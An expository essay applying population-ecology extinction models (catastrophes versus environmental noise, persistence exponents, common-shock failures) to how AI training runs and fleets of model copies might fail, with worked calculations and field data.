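# Rare large shocks versus steady noise: does the ecology of extinction explain how AI training runs and deployed fleets fail?

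## Sudden shocks, steady noise and heavy tails

Extinction risk, in population ecology, is the chance that a population dies out within a given time. Even a population that grows on average can die out, because bad luck can reduce its numbers faster than breeding restores them. *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) compares three sources of this risk. Demographic stochasticity is chance variation in individual births and deaths, which averages out in a large population. Environmental stochasticity is a nearly continuous series of small or moderate disturbances, such as good and bad seasons, that affect all individuals in much the same way. Catastrophes are sudden losses of a large part of the population. The word has only this ecological sense here and does not mean an AI disaster.

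The same mathematics can apply to systems that aren't alive. A training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model, also loses progress at random, sometimes through constant small errors and sometimes through a crash. A fleet, which is many running copies of one model or many machines controlled by one AI system, can lose its members one at a time or all at once. Whether the ecology of extinction explains these failures depends on the kind of losses and whether the system recovers between them.

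Suppose two animal populations have the same average growth and the same variance, but one rises or falls at random by about 1% a day, while the other grows smoothly and loses half its members about once a decade. The second usually dies out first. *Stationary moments, diffusion limits, and extinction times for logistic growth* (Schlomann, 2017) found in simulations that the two extinction times can differ by orders of magnitude. Working in logarithms helps show what "the same" means in this comparison.

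### Growth and loss on a logarithmic scale

Losses in a population are usually proportional. A winter that kills half the animals kills 500 out of 1,000, or 50 out of 100. Ecologists therefore follow the natural logarithm of population size, because a given proportional loss always subtracts the same amount from it. A halving subtracts 0.69, and a 99% loss subtracts 4.6. A population of 1,000 has a logarithm of 6.9. Lande counts a population as extinct when it falls to one individual, whose logarithm is zero. Without regrowth, ten halvings or two 99% losses would therefore drive a population of 1,000 extinct.

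The carrying capacity, K, is the population size at which growth stops because food or space runs out. In Lande's model, a population grows at a constant rate until it reaches K, then stays there until the next loss. A population that has been at K for ten years is therefore no safer than one that has just reached it.

The long-run growth rate is the average change in the logarithm of population size per unit of time, including random losses. It can be negative even when the ordinary average growth rate is positive. A population that alternates between gaining 50% one year and losing 40% the next has an average gain of 5% a year, but it shrinks by 10% every two years, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Lande's formula for the long-run rate with catastrophes is r − λε, where r is the growth rate between catastrophes, λ is the number of catastrophes per year and ε is the drop in log population size from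 each one. With r = 0.10 and one halving per decade, the long-run rate is 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.69, or about 3% a year.

"Once a decade" here describes a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently with a constant chance per unit of time. The gaps between events follow an exponential distribution. At a rate of one per decade, the chance of a decade with no event is exp(−1), or 37%. The chance of exactly one is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. A population that has just lost half its members is no less likely to lose half of the rest next year. NIST, the US standards agency, gives Geiger counter ticks as a natural example of such a constant rate.

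The daily jostling is a diffusion, a random movement made of very many small Gaussian steps, with no jumps. Its spread grows with the square root of time, so a daily standard deviation of 1.1% becomes about 22% over a year and 69% over a decade. These figures match the halvings because Schlomann sets the variance of the noise, σ², equal to λε², which for one halving per decade is 0.1 × 0.69², or 0.048 per year. Steady noise also lowers the long-run growth rate by half its variance, so the jostled population needs an average growth rate of about 5.5% to have the same long-run rate of 3%.

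Even with both quantities equal, the two populations differ in how much they can change in one day. For the population under steady noise, halving in a day would be a move of about sixty standard deviations, which in practice never happens.

Schlomann's construction also puts the two kinds of disturbance on one scale. A 6.7% loss ten times a year gives the same variance, 0.048, as one halving per decade, and so does a 0.7% loss a thousand times a year. The total drag on growth rises steeply as the losses become smaller and more frequent, because every event is a loss, so Schlomann raises the growth rate and the carrying capacity to compensate. With that adjustment, the disturbance becomes a diffusion in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small losses.

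Some ecologists would drop the distinction between catastrophes and ordinary variation. Tremblay (2026), in *Stochastic extinction*, argues that a catastrophe is the tail of ordinary environmental variation, and that nobody can say where the tail begins, because the measured variability of a population keeps rising as the census gets longer. This is a good argument against treating catastrophes as a natural kind, but a weaker one against comparing the models, because a Gaussian model fitted to ordinary days leaves out an overnight halving, whatever we call it. Tremblay's point does imply that a claim about shocks needs a time scale, since a month-long drought looks like a sudden drop in a yearly census and a gradual decline in a daily one.

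The mean time to extinction is the average time until a population first falls to the size that counts as extinct. It is longer than a typical population lasts, though the two are easy to confuse. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) notes that once a population is large enough to escape early extinction, its extinction time follows an exponential distribution in almost any model. If the mean is 100 years, half of such populations are extinct within 69 years and 63% within 100.

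The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far. Suppose 100 of 1,000 machines fail in their first year and 90 of the remaining 900 fail in their second. Fewer machines failed in the second year, but the hazard stayed at 10% a year. If 180 had failed instead, the hazard would have doubled to 20%.

### Rare, large and heavy-tailed

Rarity, large size and heavy tails can each occur without the others, although discussions of extreme events often treat them together. Rarity is about how often a disturbance comes, and size is how much it removes. A heavy tail is a property of the whole distribution of sizes, and means that the probability of larger disturbances falls more slowly than exponentially.

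The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and α sets how fast the tail thins out. With m = 1 and α = 2, one event in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. In an exponential distribution with the same chance of exceeding 10, only one event in 10^20 would exceed 100. When α is 2 or less, the Pareto distribution has infinite variance, so it can't be compared with a diffusion of the same variance.

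A heavy tail also changes how large totals come about. In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman imagines polling 50 students. If their heights add up to 300 feet, many of them are probably tall, but if their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one student probably has about a million. The same contrast appears with two random quantities that each average 1 but happen to sum to 10. The most likely split is about five each if their tails are light, whereas with heavy tails one is probably close to 10 and the other close to zero.

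A shock that strikes once in 50 years and always removes 99% of a population is rare and very large, but the distribution of shock sizes has no tail because every shock is the same size. A thousand years of data would contain about 20 such shocks, each recorded as a 99% loss. A shock can also be rare and harmless, such as a 2% loss once a decade.

A disturbance can also be both frequent and heavy-tailed. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, a very long series of small corrections, each based on a random sample of the data. In Wierman's simplified version, each step multiplies the current value by one random number and adds another. The value ends up with a heavy-tailed distribution even when both random numbers come from light-tailed distributions.

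Whether losses are heavy-tailed can also depend on the unit of measurement. The fraction of a population lost cannot exceed one, so it cannot have a heavy tail. On a logarithmic scale, losses of 90%, 99% and 99.9% measure 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9, and there is no upper limit. Anyone who calls a system's losses heavy-tailed should therefore say whether they are measured as a fraction, a logarithm, money, hours or some other quantity.

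### Telling shocks from noise in a record

Waiting times are the easiest thing to check, though they don't show how much damage a fault does. In a Poisson process, the variance of the number of events per period equals the mean. If a data centre averages four faults a week and the weekly variance is also about four, it is reasonable to guess that faults occur independently. A variance of twenty suggests that faults come in clusters, because one triggers the next or because several have a common cause. Gaps of exactly seven days suggest that something on a schedule is causing the faults.

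Measuring the same record over shorter intervals can help distinguish sudden shocks from steady noise by their size. Under diffusion, a standard deviation of 1.1% per day shrinks to about 0.2% per hour and keeps shrinking as the interval gets shorter, but a drop by half that happens all at once stays the same size at any resolution. The shape of the size distribution is harder to interpret. *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012) describes a reanalysis of 24 quantities that people had claimed to follow power laws (tails of the Pareto kind), which rejected seven of the claims outright.

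The hazard rate helps distinguish sudden shocks from steady noise mainly at the start of a system's life. A population that starts at its ceiling of 1,000, under steady noise of 22% a year, would have to move more than thirty standard deviations to die out in its first year. Its hazard is therefore practically zero at first and rises only as bad luck accumulates. If a single shock can remove 99.9% of the population, the hazard is present from the first day. The early hazard distinguishes the two only when one shock can cause extinction, because ten separate halvings would also take time.

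A constant hazard later in life is much weaker evidence. Ovaskainen and Meerson point out that extinction times are exponential in almost any model of an established population, so steady noise with regrowth would also produce a constant hazard. The final decline can be misleading too. In their account of strong, quickly changing environmental noise, the most probable route to extinction is a short spell of very severe conditions, which looks much like a catastrophe afterwards even though the model contains no jumps.

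Another question is whether units fail independently or together. Suppose each of ten machines has a 1% chance of failing on any day. The chance of losing all ten on the same day is one in 10^20 if they fail independently, but 1% if they fail only when a shared power supply fails. The average number of failures per day is the same in both cases, so averages can't distinguish them. An event that makes many units fail together is called a common shock. Finding one rules out independent accidents, but it doesn't show whether jumps or diffusion caused the failures, because steady environmental noise also affects every member of a population at once.

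### What a short record misses

All these tests need recorded events. Suppose a catastrophe happens on average once in 50 years and the record covers 20 years. The expected number of catastrophes in the record is 20/50 = 0.4, and the Poisson chance of finding none is exp(−0.4), or about 67%, even though a catastrophe is the event most likely to end the population. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the record would have to cover about 150 years.

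The missing event also distorts what the observer does measure. Suppose the population grows at 10% a year on the logarithmic scale between catastrophes, and each catastrophe removes 99% of it. The true long-run growth rate is 0.10 − 0.02 × 4.6, or just under 1% a year. An observer whose 20-year record contains no catastrophe will report growth of 10% a year, while one whose record contains a single catastrophe will report a decline of about 13% a year. Both estimates are far from the true rate, and counting the population more carefully would not correct either of them.

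Ovaskainen and Meerson describe a similar weakness in diffusion approximations, which capture a population's typical fluctuations near its carrying capacity but generally fail for the large ones that lead to extinction. They say field ecologists extrapolate in the same way when they use the size of ordinary fluctuations to estimate extinction risk.

Watching many units at once can make up for a short record only when the units fail independently. Observing a thousand machines for a week provides a thousand machine-weeks of evidence about faults that strike machines one by one, but only one week of evidence about a fault that would strike all of them together.

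### Carrying the terms over to AI

To apply these ideas to an AI system, we first have to choose what corresponds to the population. For a training run, it could be the quality of the model so far or the amount of finished work that a restart would preserve. For a fleet, it could be the number of copies still working properly. The choice matters because an event that is catastrophic on one measure can have no effect on another. For example, a power cut may destroy three hours of computation without changing the quality of the last saved model.

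We also need to define extinction. A training run that its developers abandon is extinct in the sense used in ecological models, but one that stops and resumes the same afternoon is not.

Another factor is renewal, the regrowth or replacement that makes up for one loss before the next. The populations in Lande's model grow back towards their carrying capacity, K, after every catastrophe, and their long survival depends on this regrowth. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task through a long chain of actions, may have no similar way to recover from an early mistake.

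The last question is whether a shock hits one unit or many at once. Just as animals in one valley go through the same winter, copies of one model share every weakness that training left in it, so the number of copies may be a poor guide to how well the fleet would survive a shock.

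## Extinction under sudden losses and under steady noise

In 1987, Shaffer ranked the three risks by how much a larger population helps against each, and judged catastrophes the worst. Under demographic stochasticity alone, the mean time to extinction rises almost exponentially with carrying capacity. Shaffer believed that it rises less than proportionally under environmental stochasticity, and only with the logarithm of carrying capacity under catastrophes. On this view, if catastrophes were the main danger, a population of a million would last only twice as long as one of a thousand. Several later authors repeated the ranking.

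Shaffer had taken the relationships for environmental stochasticity and catastrophes from other people's models, and Lande criticized both models for assuming that the population shrinks in the long run. Goodman's model of environmental stochasticity assumed this by setting the average growth rate below half the variance of the noise. The catastrophe model of Ewens and colleagues had no carrying capacity, so a growing population could become too large ever to die out, and they assumed long-run decline to make extinction certain. A shrinking population gains little from its size under any kind of disturbance, so the logarithm came from the decline and not from the catastrophes. Lande remarks that if Goodman's assumption were generally true, few species, if any, would exist today.

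Lande studied catastrophes by simplifying a model that Hanson and Tuckwell published in 1981. In their model, a population grows smoothly towards its carrying capacity, K, and catastrophes occur at random times, each removing the same fraction of the population. Hanson and Tuckwell could solve the model only numerically. Lande's simpler growth rule allowed an exact solution, in which the mean time to extinction grows as a power of K, as it does under environmental stochasticity.

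That power is the persistence exponent. If it is 1, doubling K doubles the mean time to extinction, and if it is 0.5, K has to quadruple to double that time. The exponent can easily exceed 1 under catastrophes. In Lande's example, each catastrophe removes 86% of the population. If the population grows by 10% a year between catastrophes, its mean time to extinction rises faster than K as long as they come less often than about once in 64 years. Since the exponents depend on growth, variance, and the size and frequency of losses, Lande concluded that "no general statement can be made" about which disturbance matters more in large populations.

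### A comparison on equal terms

Lande's result leaves open which disturbance is worse when both are equally strong, and to answer that, someone has to define "equally strong". Schlomann went back to Hanson and Tuckwell's smooth growth and wrote the change in population size X over a short time dt as

dX = rX(1 − X/K) dt − (1 − f)X dN

The first term is growth, which slows as X approaches K. In the second term, dN equals 1 at the moment of a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and f is the fraction of the population that survives. The average rate of catastrophes is again λ, and ε is −ln f. For steady noise, Schlomann keeps the growth term and replaces the losses with Gaussian pushes dB, which have mean zero and variance dt:

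dX = rX(1 − X/K) dt + σX dB

Schlomann gets from the first equation to the second by making the losses smaller and more frequent while holding λε² (that is, λ ln²f) equal to σ². One series of simulations began with a 96% loss every ten units of time and ended with fifty 13% losses per unit. The growth rate between losses had to rise from about 1.0 to 7.8 to keep the long-run growth rate at 0.68. The mean time to extinction rose throughout the series and levelled off at its value under steady noise.

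The table shows which quantities this procedure makes equal and which it leaves different. It uses the values from another of Schlomann's simulations, in which a catastrophe removes 99% of the population once in ten units of time and the long-run growth rate is 1 per unit. Here K is the average size that both populations would have if they could not die out.

| Quantity | Sudden losses | Steady noise |
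|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth rate | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of log population change per unit of time | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Average population size | K | K |
| Growth rate r in the equation | 1.46 | 2.06 |
| Carrying capacity in the equation | 1.46K | 2.06K |
| Standard deviation of population size | 0.60K | 1.03K |

The variance of population size is almost three times as large under steady noise as under sudden losses. This is partly because a run of good luck can carry the population under steady noise above its carrying capacity, which the population under sudden losses can never exceed. The population under steady noise also lasts longer, even though its size varies more. The two variances are matched only for changes in the logarithm of population size while the population is well below its carrying capacity.

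None of this contradicts Lande, who let the strength of each disturbance vary freely. In the earlier example, both populations grow at 3% a year in the long run. The one that halves once a decade has a persistence exponent of 1.0, and the one that steady noise moves by about 22% a year has an exponent of 1.28. With a ceiling of 1,000, the exact solutions of Lande's equations give a mean time to extinction of about 41,000 years for the first and 173,000 years for the second. If the noise doubles to 44% a year and long-run growth stays the same, the second population's exponent drops to 0.32, and steady noise becomes the greater danger.

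Whether catastrophes or steady noise is worse can also depend on what is matched. Schlomann also tried giving both populations the same growth rate and carrying capacity and setting σ² to 2λε instead of λε², which again equates their average sizes. Catastrophes were again worse in the simulations. But the two rules agree only when ε is 2, which means losses of 86%. For the population that halves once a decade, the alternative rule raises the variance of the matching noise from 0.048 to 0.139 a year. The exponent for steady noise is then 0.44, against 1.0 for the halvings, so steady noise becomes the worse of the two. Schlomann calls this alternative "perhaps less meaningful", and equal variance does seem the more natural definition of equal strength, but the claim that catastrophes are worse depends on that definition.

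### Where the exponents come from

The same argument gives both exponents. Let N be the size of a population with ceiling K. The quantity N^(−θ), where θ is positive, is tiny when the population is large and reaches 1 when one individual is left. We choose θ so that the average of this quantity stays constant while the population is below its ceiling.

Suppose bad luck has just halved the population from K to K/2, so that the quantity stands at 2^θ × K^(−θ). It will end either at K^(−θ), if the population recovers, or at 1, if it dies out. Because the average cannot change, the chance p of dying out has to satisfy

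2^θ × K^(−θ) = p + (1 − p) × K^(−θ)

This makes p almost exactly proportional to K^(−θ). The population repeatedly dips below its ceiling, and on average it takes 1/p dips before one is fatal. The mean time to extinction therefore grows as K^θ, where θ is the persistence exponent. A catastrophe can overshoot and leave less than one individual, but that changes only the constant multiplying K^θ.

It remains to find θ. Under steady noise with long-run growth rate g, one unit of time multiplies the average of N^(−θ) by exp(−θg + θ²σ²/2). This factor equals 1 when

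θ = 2g/σ²

With catastrophes, growth multiplies N^(−θ) by exp(−θr) per unit of time, and each catastrophe multiplies it by exp(θε). Averaged over a Poisson number of catastrophes, the factor is exp(−θr + λ(e^(θε) − 1)). It equals 1 when λ(e^(θε) − 1) = θr. Writing β for θε turns this into Lande's equation,

β/(e^β − 1) = λε/r

and the exponent is β/ε.

The following figures apply Lande's formulas to the two populations in the table, with the same ceiling K for both. For steady noise, σ² is 0.1 × 4.605², or 2.12, and the exponent is 2/2.12, or about 0.94. For catastrophes, r is 1 + 0.1 × 4.605, or 1.46, so λε/r is 0.315. That gives β = 1.99 and an exponent of 1.99/4.605, or about 0.43. Making K a hundred times larger therefore multiplies the mean time to extinction by about 77 under steady noise and by about 7 under catastrophes.

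The gap widens as the population ceiling rises. With a ceiling of 10,000, the exact solutions give mean extinction times of about 6,300 units under steady noise and 270 under catastrophes. With a ceiling of a million, the times are about 480,000 and 1,800.

Following a population down from 10,000 shows how the shorter times arise. One catastrophe leaves 100 animals, which take about 3.2 units of time to grow back to 10,000. Extinction usually requires two more catastrophes within that time. At an average of one catastrophe per ten units, the chance of that is about 4%, so roughly one dip in 25 is fatal. Since the dips come about ten units apart, the population lasts around 250 units.

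Steady noise has no such shortcut. The logarithm has to fall by 9.2 against a trend that raises it by 1 per unit of time. The most likely way for this to happen is a fall of 1 per unit for about nine units in a row, each about 1.4 standard deviations worse than average. The probability of such a run is on the order of one in 6,000.

The difference comes from skew, the lopsidedness of a distribution, which can differ even when variances are equal. A hundredfold loss and a hundredfold gain contribute the same amount to the variance of log population size. But with an exponent of 0.43, a hundredfold loss multiplies N^(−θ) by about 7, whereas a hundredfold gain can at most reduce it to nearly zero. One-sided losses therefore raise the average of N^(−θ) faster than symmetrical noise does, so a smaller θ is enough to balance it. In symbols, e^β is always larger than 1 + β + β²/2, and steady noise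 of the same variance contributes only those terms. So whenever the long-run growth rate is positive and the variances match, catastrophes have the lower exponent. The difference shrinks as the losses get smaller.

Sudden gains have the opposite effect. If every hundredfold loss in the worked case became a hundredfold gain, with the same variance and long-run growth rate of 1, the population would grow at 0.54 between gains and never shrink, so it could not die out. With a long-run growth rate of 0.2, it would shrink between gains and could die out. The exponents would then be 0.15 for sudden losses, 0.19 for steady noise and 0.28 for sudden gains, all with the same variance.

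The same equation appears in ruin theory, the study of how likely an insurer is to run out of money. An insurer collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims that arrive at random. Its chance of ruin falls exponentially with starting capital, at a rate called the adjustment coefficient. Log population size corresponds to capital, growth to premiums and catastrophes to claims, so the adjustment coefficient corresponds to θ. An insurer with no ceiling on its capital may grow rich enough to escape ruin forever, but carrying capacity limits a population's size, so the population keeps facing the same risk of extinction.

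Ruin theory also allows claims of different sizes, by averaging e^(θε) over all of them. This helps answer Tremblay's objection that a catastrophe is only the tail of ordinary environmental variation, because the equation doesn't require catastrophes to be a separate kind of event. We can put every rise and fall into one distribution and solve for θ, although no solution exists if the logarithmic losses have a power-law tail. A long lower tail lowers the exponent, whatever we call the events in it. In 1993, Lande similarly found it natural that the two scaling laws look alike if catastrophes are extremes of a fluctuating environment.

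Tremblay also points out that measured variability rises with the length of the census. This is a bigger problem for the matching, because it leaves no single σ² to hold equal.

### Bad conditions that last

Both of Schlomann's equations assume that random changes at one moment are independent of earlier ones. Real droughts and cold spells persist, and ecologists call noise that persists in this way coloured. *Population extinction in a fluctuating environment* (Kamenev, Meerson and Shklovskii, 2008) calculates how this persistence affects extinction. In its model, the population gains and loses one individual at a time, while Gaussian noise makes its growth rate fluctuate around an average r. The noise has a variance v and a correlation time, roughly how long a good or bad spell lasts. The paper compares the correlation time with 1/r, the time the population needs to recover.

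When strong noise changes much faster than the population recovers, the mean time to extinction is a power of K, with an exponent of r divided by the product of v and the correlation time. This is Lande's formula for steady noise in other symbols. The most likely route to extinction in this case is a short, severe spell in which the growth rate drops from r to −r and stays there until the population has almost gone. The spell has to last longer when K is larger, so larger populations are still safer.

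When bad spells last much longer than the recovery time, a large population may be no safer than a small one. For strong noise, the mean time to extinction is then roughly proportional to exp(r²/2v), which does not depend on K. The exponent is half the square of the number of standard deviations between average growth and zero growth. If growth averages 10% a year with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the factor is e^8, or about 3,000. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the factor is only about 7. Ovaskainen and Meerson explain that conditions on the way to extinction are mild in this case. The growth rate stays only slightly above zero for so long that random variation in births and deaths can drive the population extinct.

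This seriously limits the matched comparison, because a larger K still helps a growing population under catastrophes, even if only a little. A population that faces long spells of poor conditions may gain less from its size than one that suffers sudden 99% losses. But in the model of Kamenev and colleagues, the larger K is, the longer a spell must last before size stops helping. For spells of any fixed length, a large enough population benefits from its size again, because a single spell is too short to bring it down.

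Persistence and lopsidedness in environmental fluctuations are also easy to confuse in data. *Confounding Environmental Colour and Distribution Shape Leads to Underestimation* recommends that ecologists measure both persistence and the shape of the distribution, because predictions of extinction risk depend on the two together.

In both of Schlomann's equations, each animal also breeds as readily in a population of two as in one of two thousand. In many species, though, growth falters at low numbers, for instance because individuals can't find mates. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. If it is strong, a population below a critical size tends to shrink, and Ovaskainen and Meerson find some justification for treating that size as the point of extinction.

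In the worked case, suppose the critical size is just over 100. A single 99% loss from a ceiling of 10,000 is then fatal, and the mean time to extinction under catastrophes falls from 270 units to 10, the average wait for one catastrophe. Under steady noise it falls from about 6,300 to about 76. The proportional drop is larger under steady noise, but that population still lasts more than seven times as long as the one facing catastrophes.

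### Sudden die-offs in the field

All of these results are about models. In *The frequency and severity of catastrophic die-offs in vertebrates*, Reed, O'Grady and colleagues (2003) estimated how often real populations crash, using records of 88 vertebrate species from the Global Population Dynamics Database, a large collection of animal counts over time. They defined a catastrophe as a fall of 50% or more within one year, and found that a population had about a 14% chance of one per generation.

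On these figures, crashes are common in vertebrate populations. Even if each crash only halved the population, a rate of 14% per generation would reduce long-run growth by about 0.10 per generation on the logarithmic scale. A population that grows more slowly than that between crashes will decline in the long run.

The sizes of the die-offs support Tremblay. Larger die-offs were rarer, with their frequency following a modified power function, and Reed and colleagues found no sign that they had different environmental causes from smaller fluctuations. The die-offs looked like the tail of one continuous distribution, though that tail may still be thicker than a Gaussian one.

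Anderson (2015), in *Variance and extreme events in population ecology*, tested the Gaussian tail directly on 609 populations from the same database, mostly birds, mammals, insects and fishes. Ecologists usually fit such records with a growth model whose random year-to-year changes follow a Gaussian distribution on the logarithmic scale. Anderson replaced the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution, whose tails can be made thicker or thinner. At the thickest setting, a change more than five standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about 2%, compared with about 3 in 10 million for a Gaussian. Anderson classified a population as heavy-tailed if, given the data, a thick tail was more likely than not.

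Only 3–5% of the populations qualified. Birds had the highest rate, about 7% in the main model. The University of Washington's *Black swan events strike animal populations* (2017), which describes the published version of the study, reports about 4%. These figures are compatible with Reed and colleagues' 14% per generation because the two studies count different things. A vole population that halves every few years has many die-offs by Reed's definition but may have none by Anderson's, which counts only changes that are extreme for that population.

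The direction of the extreme changes matters more for the theory than their frequency. Among the events for which Anderson could find a published explanation, 87% were falls. Science News' *Improbable 'black swan' events can devastate animal populations* explains that falls are more common because animals can have only so many young in a year, but there is no such limit on how many can die. This skew toward falls lowers the persistence exponent, although Anderson's t-distribution is symmetrical and the 87% comes from a minority of cases with a known history.

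The case histories also show how crashes happen. Severe winters cut the number of grey herons in Britain in 1929, in 1940–42 and in 1962–63. The last episode was two crashes in a row, and the herons took three times longer than expected to recover. Lande's model would not reproduce this delay, because it has growth resuming at full speed the day after a loss. A population of water voles crashed when a low point in the cycle of predators coincided with a longer environmental cycle, though neither was extraordinary alone. Some crashes also made room for a rebound. After a toxic algal bloom killed many shags on the Farne Islands in 1968, young birds took over the vacant nest sites and numbers rose quickly.

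The 3–5% estimate could be too low. Half of the records covered 26 time steps or fewer, and Anderson found extreme events more often in longer records. The estimated probability of a thick tail was 0.13 for a record of 30 steps and 0.20 for one of 60. In simulations, the method tended to underestimate both the size and the probability of extreme events.

Counting errors, by contrast, can make populations look heavy-tailed when they are not. When Anderson allowed for a moderate amount of error in the counts, 8 of 26 heavy-tailed populations no longer qualified. Three other apparent cases were mistakes in the database, including a count of 27 entered as 2.

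A population model that ignores catastrophes can be badly wrong. *Reconstructing Local Population Dynamics in Noisy Metapopulations* studied this problem in two species of colonial *Anelosimus* spiders. In simulations, random catastrophes made unstable populations look stable, especially when Allee effects were strong. Other forms of noise did not cause this bias. For one of the species, estimates that ignored catastrophes could be absurd, such as a population whose only expected equilibrium was zero.

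A crash in a count may also not always mean that animals died. In their letter *Black-swan events* (2017), sent to the journal that published Anderson's study, Youngflesh and Lynch asked whether some of the crashes were temporary emigration. If seabirds skip a breeding season and return the next year, the colony count collapses and then recovers faster than breeding could explain. The counts would be as lopsided as if the birds had died, but the population would have been in much less danger.

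## What changes when losses are not replenished

Schlomann found the large gap in extinction times only among populations that grow in the long run, because the matching rule keeps the long-run growth rate positive however strong the noise is. Given time, every population in those simulations recovers from its losses. A species in steady decline does not recover, and neither does a batch of machines that nobody repairs. For them, most of the gap disappears, and what remains has the opposite sign.

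### The same shocks with less growth

This example uses a population with a ceiling of 10,000 that loses half its members once a decade on average. As before, λ is 0.1 per year, each loss measures 0.693 on the logarithmic scale, and the matching steady noise has a variance of 0.048 per year. From here on, only growth changes.

Suppose the population grows by 5% a year in the long run. With halvings, it has to grow by 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.693, or 11.9%, a year between them. Then λε/r is 0.581, which gives β = 1.003 and a persistence exponent of 1.003/0.693, or 1.45. Under steady noise the exponent is 2 × 0.05/0.048, or 2.08. With these exponents, the exact solutions of Lande's equations give a mean time to extinction of 11.8 million years under halvings and 2.03 billion years under steady noise, about 170 times as long. Lande's simpler approximation for catastrophes gives 8.5 million years under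 halvings, which would make the time under steady noise about 240 times as long.

The table repeats the calculation with less and less growth.

| Growth between halvings, per year | Long-run growth, per year | Mean time to extinction, steady noise | Mean time to extinction, halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9% | 5% | 2.03 billion years | 11.8 million years |
| 7.9% | 1% | 9,950 years | 8,340 years |
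| 6.9% | 0 | 1,770 years | 1,860 years |
| 5.0% | −1.9% | 412 years | 438 years |
| 0 | −6.9% | 128 years | 140 years |

At 1% long-run growth, the advantage of steady noise has shrunk to about a fifth. The two populations last equally long at roughly 0.4%, and below that the population facing halvings lasts slightly longer. Some growth between halvings is not enough to restore the large gap. A population that grows by 5% a year between halvings still declines, because the halvings reduce it by an average of 6.9% a year.

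The figures in the bottom row need very little mathematics. A population of 10,000 that never grows needs ln 10,000/ln 2, or 13.3, halvings to fall to one individual. Halvings only come whole, so it takes 14 of them, and at one per decade they take 140 years on average. The matching diffusion declines at the same average rate, 0.1 × 0.693, or 6.9% a year. For a population whose long-run growth rate g is negative, Lande's formula for steady noise is

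T ≈ (ln K − σ²/(2|g|)) / |g|

which gives (9.21 − 0.35)/0.0693, or 128 years.

### Why decline closes the gap

A growing population dies out only through exceptionally bad luck, which is much more likely with sudden losses than with symmetrical noise. Ordinary luck is enough to end a shrinking population. The logarithm of its size has to fall by 9.21, which takes 133 years at an average of 0.0693 a year, and the matched comparison sets the same average for both kinds of disturbance. The standard deviation of the extinction time is also similar, at about 37 years under halvings and 35 under steady noise.

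The mean time to extinction is above 133 years with shocks and below it with steady noise. Thirteen halvings reduce 10,000 animals to 1.2, just above the extinction line of one. A further loss of 18% would finish the population, but this model contains only halvings, so extinction takes a fourteenth. That last shock overshoots the line by 0.7 of a halving, which adds 7 years to the mean. Steady noise crosses the line without overshooting, and the ceiling shortens its mean by 5 years because it cuts off lucky rises above 10,000 that would have delayed extinction. The ceiling doesn't affect a population that only halves.

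The overshoot depends on the starting number. From a ceiling of 8,000, thirteen halvings end just below one individual, so there is almost no overshoot. The two times are then 130 and 125 years, and the ceiling accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Without growth, the benefit of a higher population ceiling changes more than the gap between halvings and steady noise does. With 5% long-run growth, raising the ceiling from 10,000 to a million multiplies the mean time to extinction by nearly 800 under halvings and by about 14,500 under steady noise. With no growth, the same increase adds 60 years under halvings and 66 under steady noise. Lande found the same logarithmic dependence on the ceiling, K, when the variation comes from chance in individual births and deaths. If the population declines by 6.9% a year and individuals vary as much as in Lande's illustrations, it lasts about 107 years,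 because chance deaths tend to eliminate the last few animals early. The population therefore lasts roughly a century under all three kinds of disturbance.

In ecology, too, Lande noted that many threatened species have long-run growth rates near or below zero, so a large remaining population does little to delay their extinction. For conservationists working with such a species, whether the decline comes in jumps matters much less than how fast it is.

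### Failing separately or together

A shock can also leave no survivors. Such a loss is infinite on the logarithmic scale, so no diffusion has the same variance, and the shock can't be compared with steady noise of equal variance. For units that nobody replaces, it is more useful to ask whether they fail independently or together.

Suppose 10,000 machines each have a constant hazard rate h of 0.1 per year, and nobody repairs or replaces them. If they fail independently, the next failure among j working machines comes after 1/(jh) years on average. Adding up these waits from the first failure to the last gives

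(1/h) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ (ln N + 0.58)/h

If 10,000 machines fail independently, each at a rate of 0.1 per year, and none are replaced, the last one fails after about 98 years on average. Half fail within the first 7 years, and for about the last 10 years only one machine is left. If the machines instead fail only through a shock that destroys all of them at once, and such shocks arrive at a rate λ of 0.1 per year, the average wait is 1/λ, or 10 years, whatever the size of the fleet.

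The averages are again the same in both cases. Each machine lasts ten years on average, and the expected number still working after ten years is 3,679. With independent failures, the actual number will almost certainly be within 150 of that. With the common shock, it will be either 10,000 (a 37% chance) or zero.

Whether failing together is worse than failing independently depends on how many machines the job needs. If one is enough, the job lasts 98 years under independent failures and 10 years under the common shock. If the job stops as soon as any machine fails, it lasts about nine hours under independent failures and still 10 years under the common shock. The average durations are equal for a job that can continue until about 63% of the machines have failed. Spare machines therefore protect a job that a small fraction of the machines can continue, but a common shock removes that protection.

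### Mixtures of separate and shared failures

Most real systems have both kinds of failure. The standard model for them is the Marshall–Olkin model of the late 1960s, which *Simple repair policies and decompositions for semi-coherent systems with simultaneous failures* (Lagos, Navarro and Olivero, 2026) applies to maintenance. Every possible group of units, including each single unit, has its own shock, which arrives after an exponentially distributed time and destroys the whole group. A unit fails at the first shock to any group it belongs to. For three machines, the model has seven rates: one for each machine, one for each pair, and one for all three. For twenty machines it has more than a million, so engineers simplify it.

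In Lagos and colleagues' version, all units share one level of wear that can only rise, and each has its own random tolerance for it. The units fail one at a time and independently if the wear rises smoothly, but several can fail at once if it jumps.

How long a fleet lasts depends heavily on the size of the jumps. Suppose a jump comes once a decade and destroys each surviving machine with a probability of one half, giving each machine a failure rate of 0.05 per year. The last of 10,000 machines would then survive for about 146 years, close to the 140 years for Lande's halvings. At the same individual failure rate, the last machine would survive for 196 years if machines failed independently and 20 years if they all failed in one shock. Repeated halving is therefore closer to independent failure than to total loss in one shock.

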